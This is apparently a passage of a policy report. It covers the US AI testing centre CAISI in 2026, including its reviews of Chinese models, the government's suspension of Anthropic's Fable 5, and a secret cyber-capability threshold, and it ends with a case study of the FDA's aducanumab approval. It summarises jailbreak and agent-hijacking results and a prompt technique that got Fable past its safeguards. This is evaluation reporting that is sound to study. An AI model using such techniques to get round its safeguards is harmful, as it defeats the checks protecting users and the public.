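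The centre's purposes did change. A presentation by NIST (2026) lists five focus areas for CAISI. The first is the spread of AI through the American economy, and two others are tracking competition with China and encouraging the adoption of American AI abroad. According to its current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre still studies dangers, but only "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The same page lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments among its jobs. While AISI's change of name mainly removed bias as a subject, Lutnick's change added a commercial purpose, so CAISI now has a stake in how American models compare with Chinese ones.

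### The events of 2026

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director. The White House removed him four days later. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Chris Fall replaced Burns. In May the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, without explanation.

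On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause would last while agencies carried out a new executive order on AI. Fall resigned after a few months in the job, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then.

In the autumn, the centre was renamed a second time, from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers the term "SI" to "AI". Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, describes the new label as part of an effort to change the public story about the technology. The renaming seems to have changed little else, since the centre's list of tasks is almost word for word the one Lutnick issued in 2025.

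In November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two former officials who asked for anonymity. It does not identify the office, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The claim is consistent with the year's other events, but the evidence is thin.

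CAISI has been short of money throughout. Congress gives it $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about an eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, because it also counts a $10 million loan spread over two years, which brings CAISI's total this year to about $15 million. CAISI still has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money, which suggests it values the tests, though it is a little awkward for an evaluator to have a company it tests lobby for its budget.

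### What CAISI stopped publishing

Since the June instruction, CAISI has published assessments of Chinese models, guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, and the draft on uplift studies, according to NIST's list of the centre's publications. The Associated Press's statement that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad.

The table lists the main model assessments since the centre was renamed in 2025. It draws on CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and CAISI's page about Kimi K2 Thinking. The DeepSeek entries rely on Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

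| Published or tested | Model | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Well behind leading US models across 19 benchmarks |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Most capable Chinese model at its release |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the best US models |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Similar overall to a US model from December 2025 |
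| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with AISI) | Reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average; the best US models reached 28.5 |

NIST also lists a later item on GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. Every model in these reports is Chinese. CAISI's predecessor had published tests of American models, including Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both published jointly with AISI in late 2024. Since the 2025 renaming, NIST has listed no assessment devoted to an American model.

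The two accounts can both be roughly right. CAISI stopped publishing model reviews in June and started again with Chinese models less than six weeks later. Reviews of American models have not resumed, but they had already stopped appearing on the list a year before the instruction. The exact terms of the instruction are uncertain because the Journal relied on unnamed sources.

Some American results still reach the public. CAISI's reports on Chinese models include the scores of American models for comparison. In the GLM-5.2 report, for example, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on a test of writing working exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws), while GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. Companies sometimes reveal CAISI's findings themselves. OpenAI told CyberScoop that work with NIST had turned up two new vulnerabilities in one of its agents. OpenAI's engineers had dismissed them as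 "useless" to an attacker until researchers found a way to combine them with a known method of hijacking agents. Findings like this make an evaluator worth having, and the public learned of this one because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

### The DeepSeek evaluation and what followed

CAISI's September 2025 report on DeepSeek is the clearest example of what happens when sound measurements are presented in a partisan way. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. DeepSeek's best model trailed the best American model on almost every benchmark, and the gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their material. When testers used a common jailbreak, that model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, against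 8% for the American models.

Bad luck in the choice of questions could hardly explain differences this large. But the evaluation's title included the words "Finds Shortcomings and Risks", and Lutnick said at the launch that the evaluation showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI also measured how often the models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, but did not run a matching test for official American ones.

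Eric Hartford, who develops open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), attacked the report in a post called "The Demonization of DeepSeek". He objected that CAISI had found no backdoor, spyware or data theft, and that a downloaded model running on someone's own computer doesn't have to send anything to China. Both points are fair, but they don't address the hijacking or jailbreak results, which matter wherever the model runs.

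The report's defenders valued it as a warning. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials in June asking them to let CAISI's research be published "to the extent possible". He praised the DeepSeek work for helping developers "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". CAISI's measurements don't show whether DeepSeek is unsafe, because that depends on how it is used. A hijacked agent poses little risk to a firm that uses DeepSeek to summarize public documents on an isolated computer, but a large one if the firm connects it to customer email.

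CAISI's later reports are better written. Their titles are neutral, and the report on GLM-5.2 includes results that favour the Chinese model. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it, and public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI also explained that it had run the model on its own servers, so results from the developer's service might differ. It wrote that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release, which appropriately conveys uncertainty, although CAISI did not give a probability range.

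In the joint test with AISI, Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. This proves that the model can do it but gives little information about how often, since the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from under 1% to about 45%. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on the exploit test in the first report and 24% in the second. The difference is too small to matter for any decision, but it shows that repeated tests of the same model can vary by a few points.

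Publishing mainly on foreign models damages CAISI's credibility, even if every figure is correct. Suppose half of American models and half of Chinese models have a serious flaw, and an evaluator tests 20 of each but reports only on the Chinese ones. Readers will hear of about ten flawed Chinese models and no flawed American ones.

The imbalance has innocent explanations. Anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model and test it, while American companies give CAISI early access under confidential agreements. CAISI also ran most of its comparisons on American models, so readers can learn how far ahead those models are, but not which weaknesses CAISI found in the ones most Americans use. Such selection is politicization only if it serves a political aim, and the public cannot check whether it does.

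### The evidence behind the order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* explains that Mythos 5 was the same model without the strict safeguards on biology and cyber tasks, and that only a few trusted organisations could use it. Amazon researchers then found prompts that got Fable to do security work they believed its safeguards should have stopped. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to the White House.

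At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter banned all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The department had imposed the ban using export controls, which normally regulate the sale of weapons, chips and sensitive software to other countries.

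The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. The company had also seen a report that it believed had led to the order. It said the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them without a jailbreak.

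Anthropic distinguished this narrow technique from a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Before the launch, government testers, AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding one. Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models, and about six could write the same demonstration code, though it conceded that Amazon's finding was a "borderline case", as Paubox reported.

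Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report and took Anthropic's side. "It's not a jailbreak," she wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), describing the prompts as ones that defenders need. She told Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research. But in Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, she also said that the researchers had been trying to get past Fable's guardrails to the underlying Mythos model, and that their output could be turned into working attack code in several stages. She added that they had used only known flaws and flaws they had planted themselves, and had found nothing new in real software.

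Moussouris got the report from Anthropic, so she was not a neutral choice of reader, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar case in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). Other experts warned in Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* that the restriction could backfire, because defenders use the same tools as attackers.

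Their main argument was about what Fable added to the risk. Let p₁ be the chance of a serious attack with Fable on the market, and p₀ the chance if the government withdraws it and attackers fall back on other models. If L is the loss from an attack and C the cost of withdrawal, withdrawing the model is worthwhile when:

(p₁ − p₀)L > C

Suppose withdrawing a model would do an amount of harm C, and an attack would do 99 times as much. If the probability of an attack is 5% with the model available (p₁) and 4.9% with it withdrawn (p₀), withdrawal reduces the expected harm from an attack by only about a tenth of C, so the government should leave the model alone. If p₀ is 2%, withdrawal reduces the expected harm by nearly three times C. Anthropic claimed that other models could do the same work, which would mean that p₀ was close to p₁.

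The weak point in that claim is that Amazon tried its technique on easy targets. The critics were right if the technique only made Fable do what GPT-5.5 already did, but if it gave access to the full abilities of Mythos, a demonstration on simple flaws would greatly understate the danger. Someone needed to test the technique on hard targets, with other models for comparison, and CAISI had the staff and access to do it. If CAISI ran that test before the order, neither it nor the Commerce Department published the result.

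### Who decided

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, issued the order, but the decision was made higher up. Senior officials chose to cut off access, and Trump approved it soon afterwards, the Washington Examiner reported. Transformer's summary of Politico's reporting lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Lutnick, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and several White House staff among those who joined the early discussions, but nobody from CAISI.

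An anonymous White House official quoted by Politico said that officials turned to export controls only after spending hours begging Anthropic to cooperate. Bove (2026) noted in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had turned down requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. These attempts give the government a better case than its letter alone did, since officials who believe a danger is urgent can't negotiate indefinitely, but they don't strengthen the evidence against Anthropic's product.

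Observers disagreed about the real motive for the order. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* lists three explanations: the jailbreak, the quarrel with the Pentagon, and anger that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission. Allies of the administration denied that the quarrel played a part, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). A published finding would have given people something to check the jailbreak explanation against, though it would not have ended the speculation.

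Some critics blamed Anthropic. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Yann LeCun, the former head of AI research at Meta, who accused Amodei of "ridiculous fear mongering" and said, "One reaps what one sows." Two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory testing of frontier models by qualified third parties. That is consistent with objecting to an order that gave no reasons, and Anthropic said in its statement that government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

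### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos 5. In his letter, quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), he found "appropriate safeguards" in place for "certain trusted partners" to use the model. These partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The department removed the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable was back online worldwide by the next day. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban also cut off cyber defenders in allied countries, and that the European Union lost access to Mythos only days after Anthropic offered it.

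Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a program that screens requests to the model. According to Anthropic (2026), it blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company wrote that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The classifier was built to catch Amazon's technique, so the 99% figure is little evidence of how well it would block others.

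Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious use. The two sides settled these terms in private. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as the Miami Herald reported. By saying "approve", a cabinet minister was giving a verdict on the model, and his published reasons were short enough to fit in a social media post.

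### Did CAISI's findings count?

Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations "seem to have had little influence over what actually happened", which is probably right about the decision to impose the order. Fall had been briefed on the model's abilities and his office seems to have tested it days before the shutdown, yet the letter to Anthropic cited no test. Research from a rival company, passed on by its chief executive, triggered the order. Transformer's conclusion also fits the report that CAISI's researchers thought the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If they thought so before the order, officials either did not ask them or were not persuaded. If they formed that view only during the talks, the government acted before its testers had reached a conclusion.

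The claim goes too far when applied to the lifting of the order. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials on the Monday after the shutdown, and CAISI tested the new classifier before the controls were lifted. The Miami Herald wrote that CAISI "approved" the safeguards. It would have been hard for Lutnick to declare the safeguards appropriate if his own department's testers had just broken them.

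That gave CAISI some influence, but it may have been more able to block a deal than to shape one. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, were already pressing the Commerce Department to restore access. A good test result gave officials a respectable reason to do what two of the most powerful people in the government wanted. The real test of CAISI's influence would have been a bad result, which didn't happen. The public also has only Anthropic's word for what CAISI concluded, which is a poor substitute for a report even if the company quoted CAISI accurately.

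### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, ten days before the shutdown, Trump signed an order that was supposed to provide a calmer way of handling such models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (order 14409) required the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security to create, within 60 days, a classified process for benchmarking the cyber abilities of AI models and setting the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

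The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, makes that determination. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. NIST, and so CAISI, is listed only among the bodies consulted on the design of the process. Its omission from the list for the determination matters more, because a body can help design a test without having any say in what counts as passing.

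The order is less clear about who applies the threshold to a particular model. It lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a model is covered but does not name an agency. The NSA is the most likely to answer, because it sets the threshold and can handle the classified tests, while CAISI's remit covers only unclassified evaluations.

The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the government can help choose. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence. The scheme covers only cyber abilities, so it would exclude a model that was dangerous solely because of its knowledge of biological viruses. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the order did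 not define a covered model or provide new money for the work.

The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic before this system existed, and under a different legal power. Its action changed what "voluntary" meant to other companies. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had allowed a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the threat of another shutdown meant companies in effect needed permission when the government made a request. The think tank is left-leaning and critical of Trump, but OpenAI's own response supports its argument. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called the delay "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with the government to reach general release, which suggests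 that it did not feel free to refuse.

### Whether the threshold should be secret

Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. There is a serious case for keeping at least part of the process secret. If developers can see the test questions, they can train a model to do well, or badly, on them. The questions may reveal software flaws that the NSA knows about and its adversaries don't. Criminals could also use a detailed public ranking of attack skills to choose which model to try first. NSA testers know how real attacks on defended networks work, and much of that knowledge is classified, so a purely public test might be worse.

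This case is much stronger for the questions than for the threshold. IAPS, a think tank, identified the definition of a covered model as one of the most consequential matters the order left open. The Atlantic Council accepts that some technical details may have to stay classified, but argues that companies cannot plan around a standard they cannot see. A secret threshold also fails as a criterion set in advance, because even if the NSA fixes it before the results come in, outsiders can't tell whether it was changed afterwards or whether a company the president favours faced the same one as Anthropic.

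CAISI's GLM-5.2 report shows that an evaluator can describe private tests without publishing the questions. It covers several such tests, including the one for hijacked agents and a set of 30 malicious cyber requests, and describes what each test measured, how CAISI scored the answers and how the models did. The NSA could publish that much about many of its tests, although it would probably have to leave out some whose subject alone would reveal a secret.

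The NSA has another problem that better secrecy rules would not fix. According to Chatham House, Anthropic engineers reportedly help the agency use Mythos in cyber operations against foreign adversaries. The NSA therefore decides which models are dangerous enough to need early government access, and also benefits from early access to the models best at cyberattacks. It may apply the threshold honestly, but secrecy prevents others from checking.

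### Whether CAISI should be close to the White House

Those who welcome the informal reporting described by the Associated Press think it could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. The June events support the point about prominence, since CAISI had tested Fable but had no part in the decision. No one in the federal government is legally required to listen to CAISI, so reporting directly to the president's staff might be the only way for it to be heard in time. AISI's reports reach the prime minister partly because its technology chief also advises him. Transformer reported that CAISI was expected to play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards for AI models, which would be easier with White House support.

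So far the money is only hoped for. The Associated Press still put the centre's annual allocation at $10 million in November, and the White House talked instead about Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report by his science advisers on risks.

Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The public record contains no proven case of a changed finding, but it does show that a director was removed after four days and that there was an order to stop publishing. Staff who remember both may soften a report before anyone asks them to. This is harder to detect when advice is informal, because a phone call to the White House may leave no record, whereas reporting through a department leaves drafts and memos that Congress can ask for.

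CAISI could work closely with the White House and still publish its results. If it briefed the White House first and published a version without the dangerous details a few days later, officials would get early warning and outsiders could still compare CAISI's findings with the government's actions. In 2026 CAISI moved closer to the White House while its reports on American models stayed private, so when there is no public warning about a model, readers cannot tell whether CAISI found no problems or was told not to disclose them.

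## Aducanumab: a drug approval on conflicting trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to give the kind of yes-or-no verdict that AISI refuses to give, even when the evidence is unclear, because a company cannot sell a new medicine in America until the agency approves it. The FDA works under a legal standard, consults outside experts in public and publishes its staff's reviews of the drugs it approves. In June 2021 it approved aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, although two large trials had given conflicting results and its own statisticians had advised against approval. Investigators later published enough of the internal record to show how the agency got from the finding to the verdict.

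### How the FDA gets to a yes or no

Since 1962 US law has required "substantial evidence" that a drug works, from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". The FDA has usually taken the plural to mean two successful trials, though since 1997 it has been able to accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence.

The main reason for wanting two successful trials is that a useless drug is much less likely to pass both than to pass one. By the usual statistical standard, such a drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to beat a placebo in any one trial. The chance of it doing so in both of two trials is 0.025², or one in 1,600. If a company runs two trials and needs only one to succeed, the chance of a false success is 1 − 0.975², or about 4.9%, almost 80 times the chance when both must succeed.

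Physicians, statisticians and pharmacologists at the FDA each review the company's data and write up their conclusions. A senior official makes the decision and may overrule any of the reviewers. In difficult cases the agency also consults an advisory committee of outside experts, who hear from the company and the staff, then vote in public. The FDA generally follows the vote but doesn't have to.

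Accelerated approval is a quicker route for drugs that treat serious diseases lacking good treatments. It is separate from the FDA's emergency authorisations during the pandemic. The company may rely on a surrogate endpoint, such as a scan or blood test result, in place of a benefit patients would notice. The effect on the surrogate must be "reasonably likely" to predict that benefit, and the company must run a further trial to check. Congress has in effect lowered the decision threshold for patients who would lose most by waiting. The FDA's scientists therefore have one less value judgement to make, but "reasonably likely" has no numerical definition in the law.

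### One success and one failure

Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Its maker, Biogen, began two trials of identical design in 2015, EMERGE and ENGAGE. Patients with early Alzheimer's received a low dose, a high dose or a placebo every four weeks. After 78 weeks, the researchers compared how far the groups had declined on a scale from 0 to 18, where higher scores mean worse impairment. To score a patient, a clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows them well, then rates six areas, such as memory and personal care.

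The figures below come from *Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer’s Disease* (Budd Haeberlein, Aisen and colleagues, 2022). Many of the researchers worked for Biogen.

| High dose compared with placebo | EMERGE | ENGAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the whole trial | 1,638 | 1,647 |
| Difference in decline, in points | −0.39 | +0.03 |
| 95% interval | −0.69 to −0.09 | −0.26 to +0.33 |
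| Change in rate of decline | 22% slower | 2% faster |
| High-dose patients with brain swelling | 35% | 36% |

Biogen stopped both trials early, in March 2019, after an interim analysis of about half the patients estimated each trial's chance of eventual success. Under a rule fixed beforehand, the trials counted as futile if that chance was below 20% for every dose in both. The analysis pooled data from the two trials to predict how the remaining patients would do, which assumed that the drug would work about equally well in each. But the trials' results were already diverging. When Biogen later calculated the high dose's chances separately, it got 59% for EMERGE and 0% for ENGAGE, so the trials would not have counted as futile. Setting criteria in advance protects against changing the test to suit the result, but these criteria relied on an assumption that nobody checked before the trials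 were stopped.

Biogen then analysed all the data it had collected up to the day before the announcement, 65% more than the interim analysis had used. EMERGE had succeeded and ENGAGE had failed.

The company mainly attributed the conflicting results to dosing. Partway through the trials, it had raised the high-dose target for carriers of a gene variant that increases the risk of Alzheimer's, who made up about two-thirds of participants. By then, ENGAGE had enrolled more of its patients than EMERGE had. *Disease-modifying treatments in Alzheimer's disease* puts the share who reached full dosing at 29% in EMERGE and 22% in ENGAGE. ENGAGE's high-dose group also happened to include a few more patients who declined extremely fast. Both explanations are plausible, but researchers came up with them after seeing the results, and a careful search will find some difference between almost any two trials.

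Tristan Massie, the FDA's statistical reviewer, instead doubted the successful trial, EMERGE. Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say* reports that he thought the result might reflect unusual decline in the placebo group, or patients working out which treatment they were on. Brain swelling led to extra scans and sometimes missed doses, so patients and families could have guessed that they were getting the drug and given more hopeful answers. Guessing cannot be the whole explanation, though, because swelling was just as common in ENGAGE, where the drug showed no benefit.

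Averaging the two results, weighted by their precision, gives a difference of −0.18 points, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to +0.03. The trials' designers had planned to detect a difference of 0.5. If the drug worked equally well in both trials, chance would produce a gap this wide between their results about one time in 20. The evidence therefore fits either a small benefit or none, and another trial was the obvious way to find out which.

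### The briefing document and the vote

Two months after the trials stopped, Biogen's head of research met at a conference with Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office, and discussed the data. The agency and the company soon set up a joint working group. The House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees found in *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022) that the two sides had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in a year. The full number is unknown because the FDA did not keep complete records.

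Frequent contact was defensible because FDA guidance encourages it, the data were complicated, and no existing treatment slowed the disease. Leaving out the statisticians was much harder to defend. They took part at first, but the group stopped inviting them in about October 2019, after they had raised concerns about the analyses.

The FDA and a company normally give an advisory committee separate briefing documents. For aducanumab they wrote one together, which the agency had done only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. FDA staff asked Biogen to move an agency-written paragraph into the company's section. The statisticians saw a draft two or three days before their comments were due. Pink Sheet's *Biogen's Aducanumab* reports that the finished document described EMERGE as persuasive despite ENGAGE's failure, but also included the statisticians' dissent and their call for a new trial.

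Massie presented the dissenting statistical review at the committee's meeting on 6 November 2020, and the members kept returning to it. "[T]here is no compelling, substantial evidence of treatment effect or disease slowing," he said, as quoted in RAPS's *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*. Outsiders who had only a few hours with the data could question the favourable account because one of the agency's own staff had set out the case against it.

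The main question was whether EMERGE, together with a small earlier trial called PRIME, was good enough evidence that the drug worked, given ENGAGE. Ten members voted no, none voted yes and one was uncertain. Pharmacy Times' *FDA Committee Does Not Recommend Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer Disease* also reports the votes on narrower questions. One member thought that EMERGE was strong evidence on its own, eight did not and two were uncertain. None thought that PRIME supported the drug's effectiveness. The most favorable vote was on whether aducanumab had a strong effect on the biology of the disease. Five members said yes and six were uncertain, although Pharmacy Times printed the five yes votes as noes.

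### Approval by another route

The FDA kept considering ordinary approval until 7 April 2021, when an internal council of senior experts also responded unfavourably. Within three weeks the agency's leaders had switched to accelerated approval, using amyloid reduction as the surrogate. Dunn had told the advisory committee the previous November that the FDA was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy". The agency had also written in its own 2018 guidance that there was "no sufficiently reliable evidence" that such a measure would predict a benefit.

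Neither the committee nor the council had considered the new route. At a meeting on 26 April, most senior officials supported it, including Patrizia Cavazzoni, the director of the FDA's drug centre. The head of biostatistics dissented, finding too little evidence for any kind of approval.

The law allowed the switch, and the FDA had mentioned accelerated approval as an option in 2019. But the agency chose the new criterion when everyone already knew that aducanumab had failed the old one and would pass the new one. An outside panel could have judged whether the science supported the change or officials just wanted to approve the drug. But Cavazzoni wrote in *FDA's Decision to Approve New Treatment for Alzheimer's Disease* that the option "was not discussed by the Advisory Committee".

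The FDA approved aducanumab on 7 June. About two weeks later it released its internal memos, one of which stated that "[t]he primary statistical review does not recommend approval", as MM+M's *Memos reveal extent of FDA’s internal discord over Aduhelm* reported. Three committee members had resigned by then. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard, called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history".

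FDA approval did not guarantee that patients would get the drug. Biogen priced it at $56,000 a year and later halved the price. Several large hospitals, private insurers and the Department of Veterans Affairs declined to offer or pay for it. In April 2022 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. Medicare pays for what is "reasonable and necessary", a different test from the FDA's. Some specialists thought Medicare was second-guessing the FDA, and *Public Policy Should Foster Alzheimer’s Treatment Availability* argued against the limit while it was still a draft. Biogen had projected sales of up to $18 billion a year, but it earned $3 million from the drug in 2021.

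Official inquiries mostly criticised how the FDA had reached its decision. The agency's internal review found that its dealings with Biogen before the application were appropriate, though they "exceeded the norm in some respects". It also found that the joint briefing document was a mistake when staff disagreed so strongly. Congressional investigators called the approval process "rife with irregularities". In January 2025 the health department's inspector general raised concerns about three of the 24 accelerated approvals it had examined, including aducanumab's.

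Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling the drug that year and end the follow-up trial, citing commercial reasons rather than safety or effectiveness. The FDA had given it until August 2029 to finish the trial, so the drug left the market before anyone had learned whether it worked.

### The FDA's defence and the drugs that came later

In *Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer Disease*, Dunn, Stein and Cavazzoni (2021) made a better case for approval than the approval process would suggest. They agreed with the committee that the trials did not convincingly show a benefit, but argued that Congress had created accelerated approval for cases like this, when a serious disease has no good treatment and the evidence is promising but incomplete. Aducanumab had cleared amyloid in every trial that measured it. Earlier antibodies had failed, but they had removed little or no amyloid,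 and newer ones that removed more seemed to slow decline.

The three officials also weighed the harm of waiting. Patients would not regain brain function they lost during another long trial, and many had told the FDA that they would accept some uncertainty for earlier access. About 41% of patients on the drug had swelling or small bleeds visible on brain scans, compared with 10% on placebo, but roughly three-quarters of these cases caused no symptoms. If the follow-up trial failed, the FDA could withdraw the drug.

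Later trials supported the part of this argument about amyloid. In a trial of 1,795 patients, lecanemab, another antibody that clears amyloid, slowed decline by 0.45 points on the same scale, or 27%. Donanemab slowed it by 0.70 points, or 29%. A third antibody, gantenerumab, removed less amyloid than its developers had hoped and failed in both of its large trials. An advisory committee voted 6–0 in 2023 that lecanemab's trial had confirmed a benefit, and according to a headline in Pink Sheet's *Biogen’s Aducanumab Falls Hard At Panel Review*, the FDA saw the drug's data as "vindicating its approach".

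The vindication applies more to the surrogate than to aducanumab. The high dose reduced amyloid in ENGAGE by about 83% as much as in EMERGE. If benefit rose in proportion to the amyloid removed, and EMERGE's estimate were exactly right, patients in ENGAGE should have gained about 0.33 points. The largest benefit within ENGAGE's 95% interval is 0.26. A smaller true benefit would fit both trials, but amyloid reduction does not explain why EMERGE succeeded and ENGAGE failed. *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint*, which is favourable to the measure, treats ENGAGE's high-dose group as an outlier.

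The FDA was probably right that removing enough amyloid helps a little, but that does not show that the evidence available in June 2021 justified approval. By that spring the agency had encouraging early results for lecanemab and donanemab, some of them newer than the committee meeting. It could have taken them back to the committee, which would have delayed the decision by perhaps a few months. The follow-up trial was the weakest part of the defence of the approval, because its eight-year deadline gave the FDA little chance of correcting a mistake quickly.

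### Approvals made just before a deadline

The FDA's deadline for deciding on aducanumab was 7 March 2021, later extended to 7 June, the day it approved the drug. Such deadlines date from a 1992 law under which drug companies pay fees to help fund reviews, and the FDA aims to finish most reviews on time. The target was six months for urgent applications and 12 months for ordinary ones, later cut to ten.

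Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied the effects of review deadlines in "Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems" (2008), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They found that approvals bunched up in the weeks before the deadlines once the deadlines took effect. They also compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time.

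| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer dropped at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means that if 2% of other drugs were later withdrawn, about 10% of drugs approved just before a deadline would be. The interval is very wide because few drugs are withdrawn. On the same assumption, the true figure could be anywhere from just under 3% to 36%.

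Such small numbers left the result open to challenge. Clark Nardinelli and two FDA colleagues replied in the same journal that the study had misclassified some drugs, and that the link with safety problems was no longer statistically significant once they corrected the data. Carpenter and colleagues accepted some corrections but maintained that the pattern held. A larger analysis that Carpenter published with other researchers in 2012 reached a similar conclusion.

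Even a solid correlation would not prove that hurry caused the problems, because reviewers may approve easy drugs early and leave the hard ones until the deadline. But the comparison group also included drugs approved after their deadlines, which were presumably hard cases too. The study gives moderate evidence that deadlines make some verdicts worse and good evidence that deadlines affect when officials reach them. AI evaluators often have a few weeks before a release, while the FDA has six months or more.

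### What the FDA has changed

In December 2022, Congress let the FDA require that a follow-up trial be under way before granting accelerated approval, and made it easier to withdraw a drug whose trial fails or never finishes. The law directly addresses aducanumab's eight-year deadline. After the case, the FDA itself planned to keep better records of its contacts with companies, handle scientific disagreements earlier and limit joint briefing documents.

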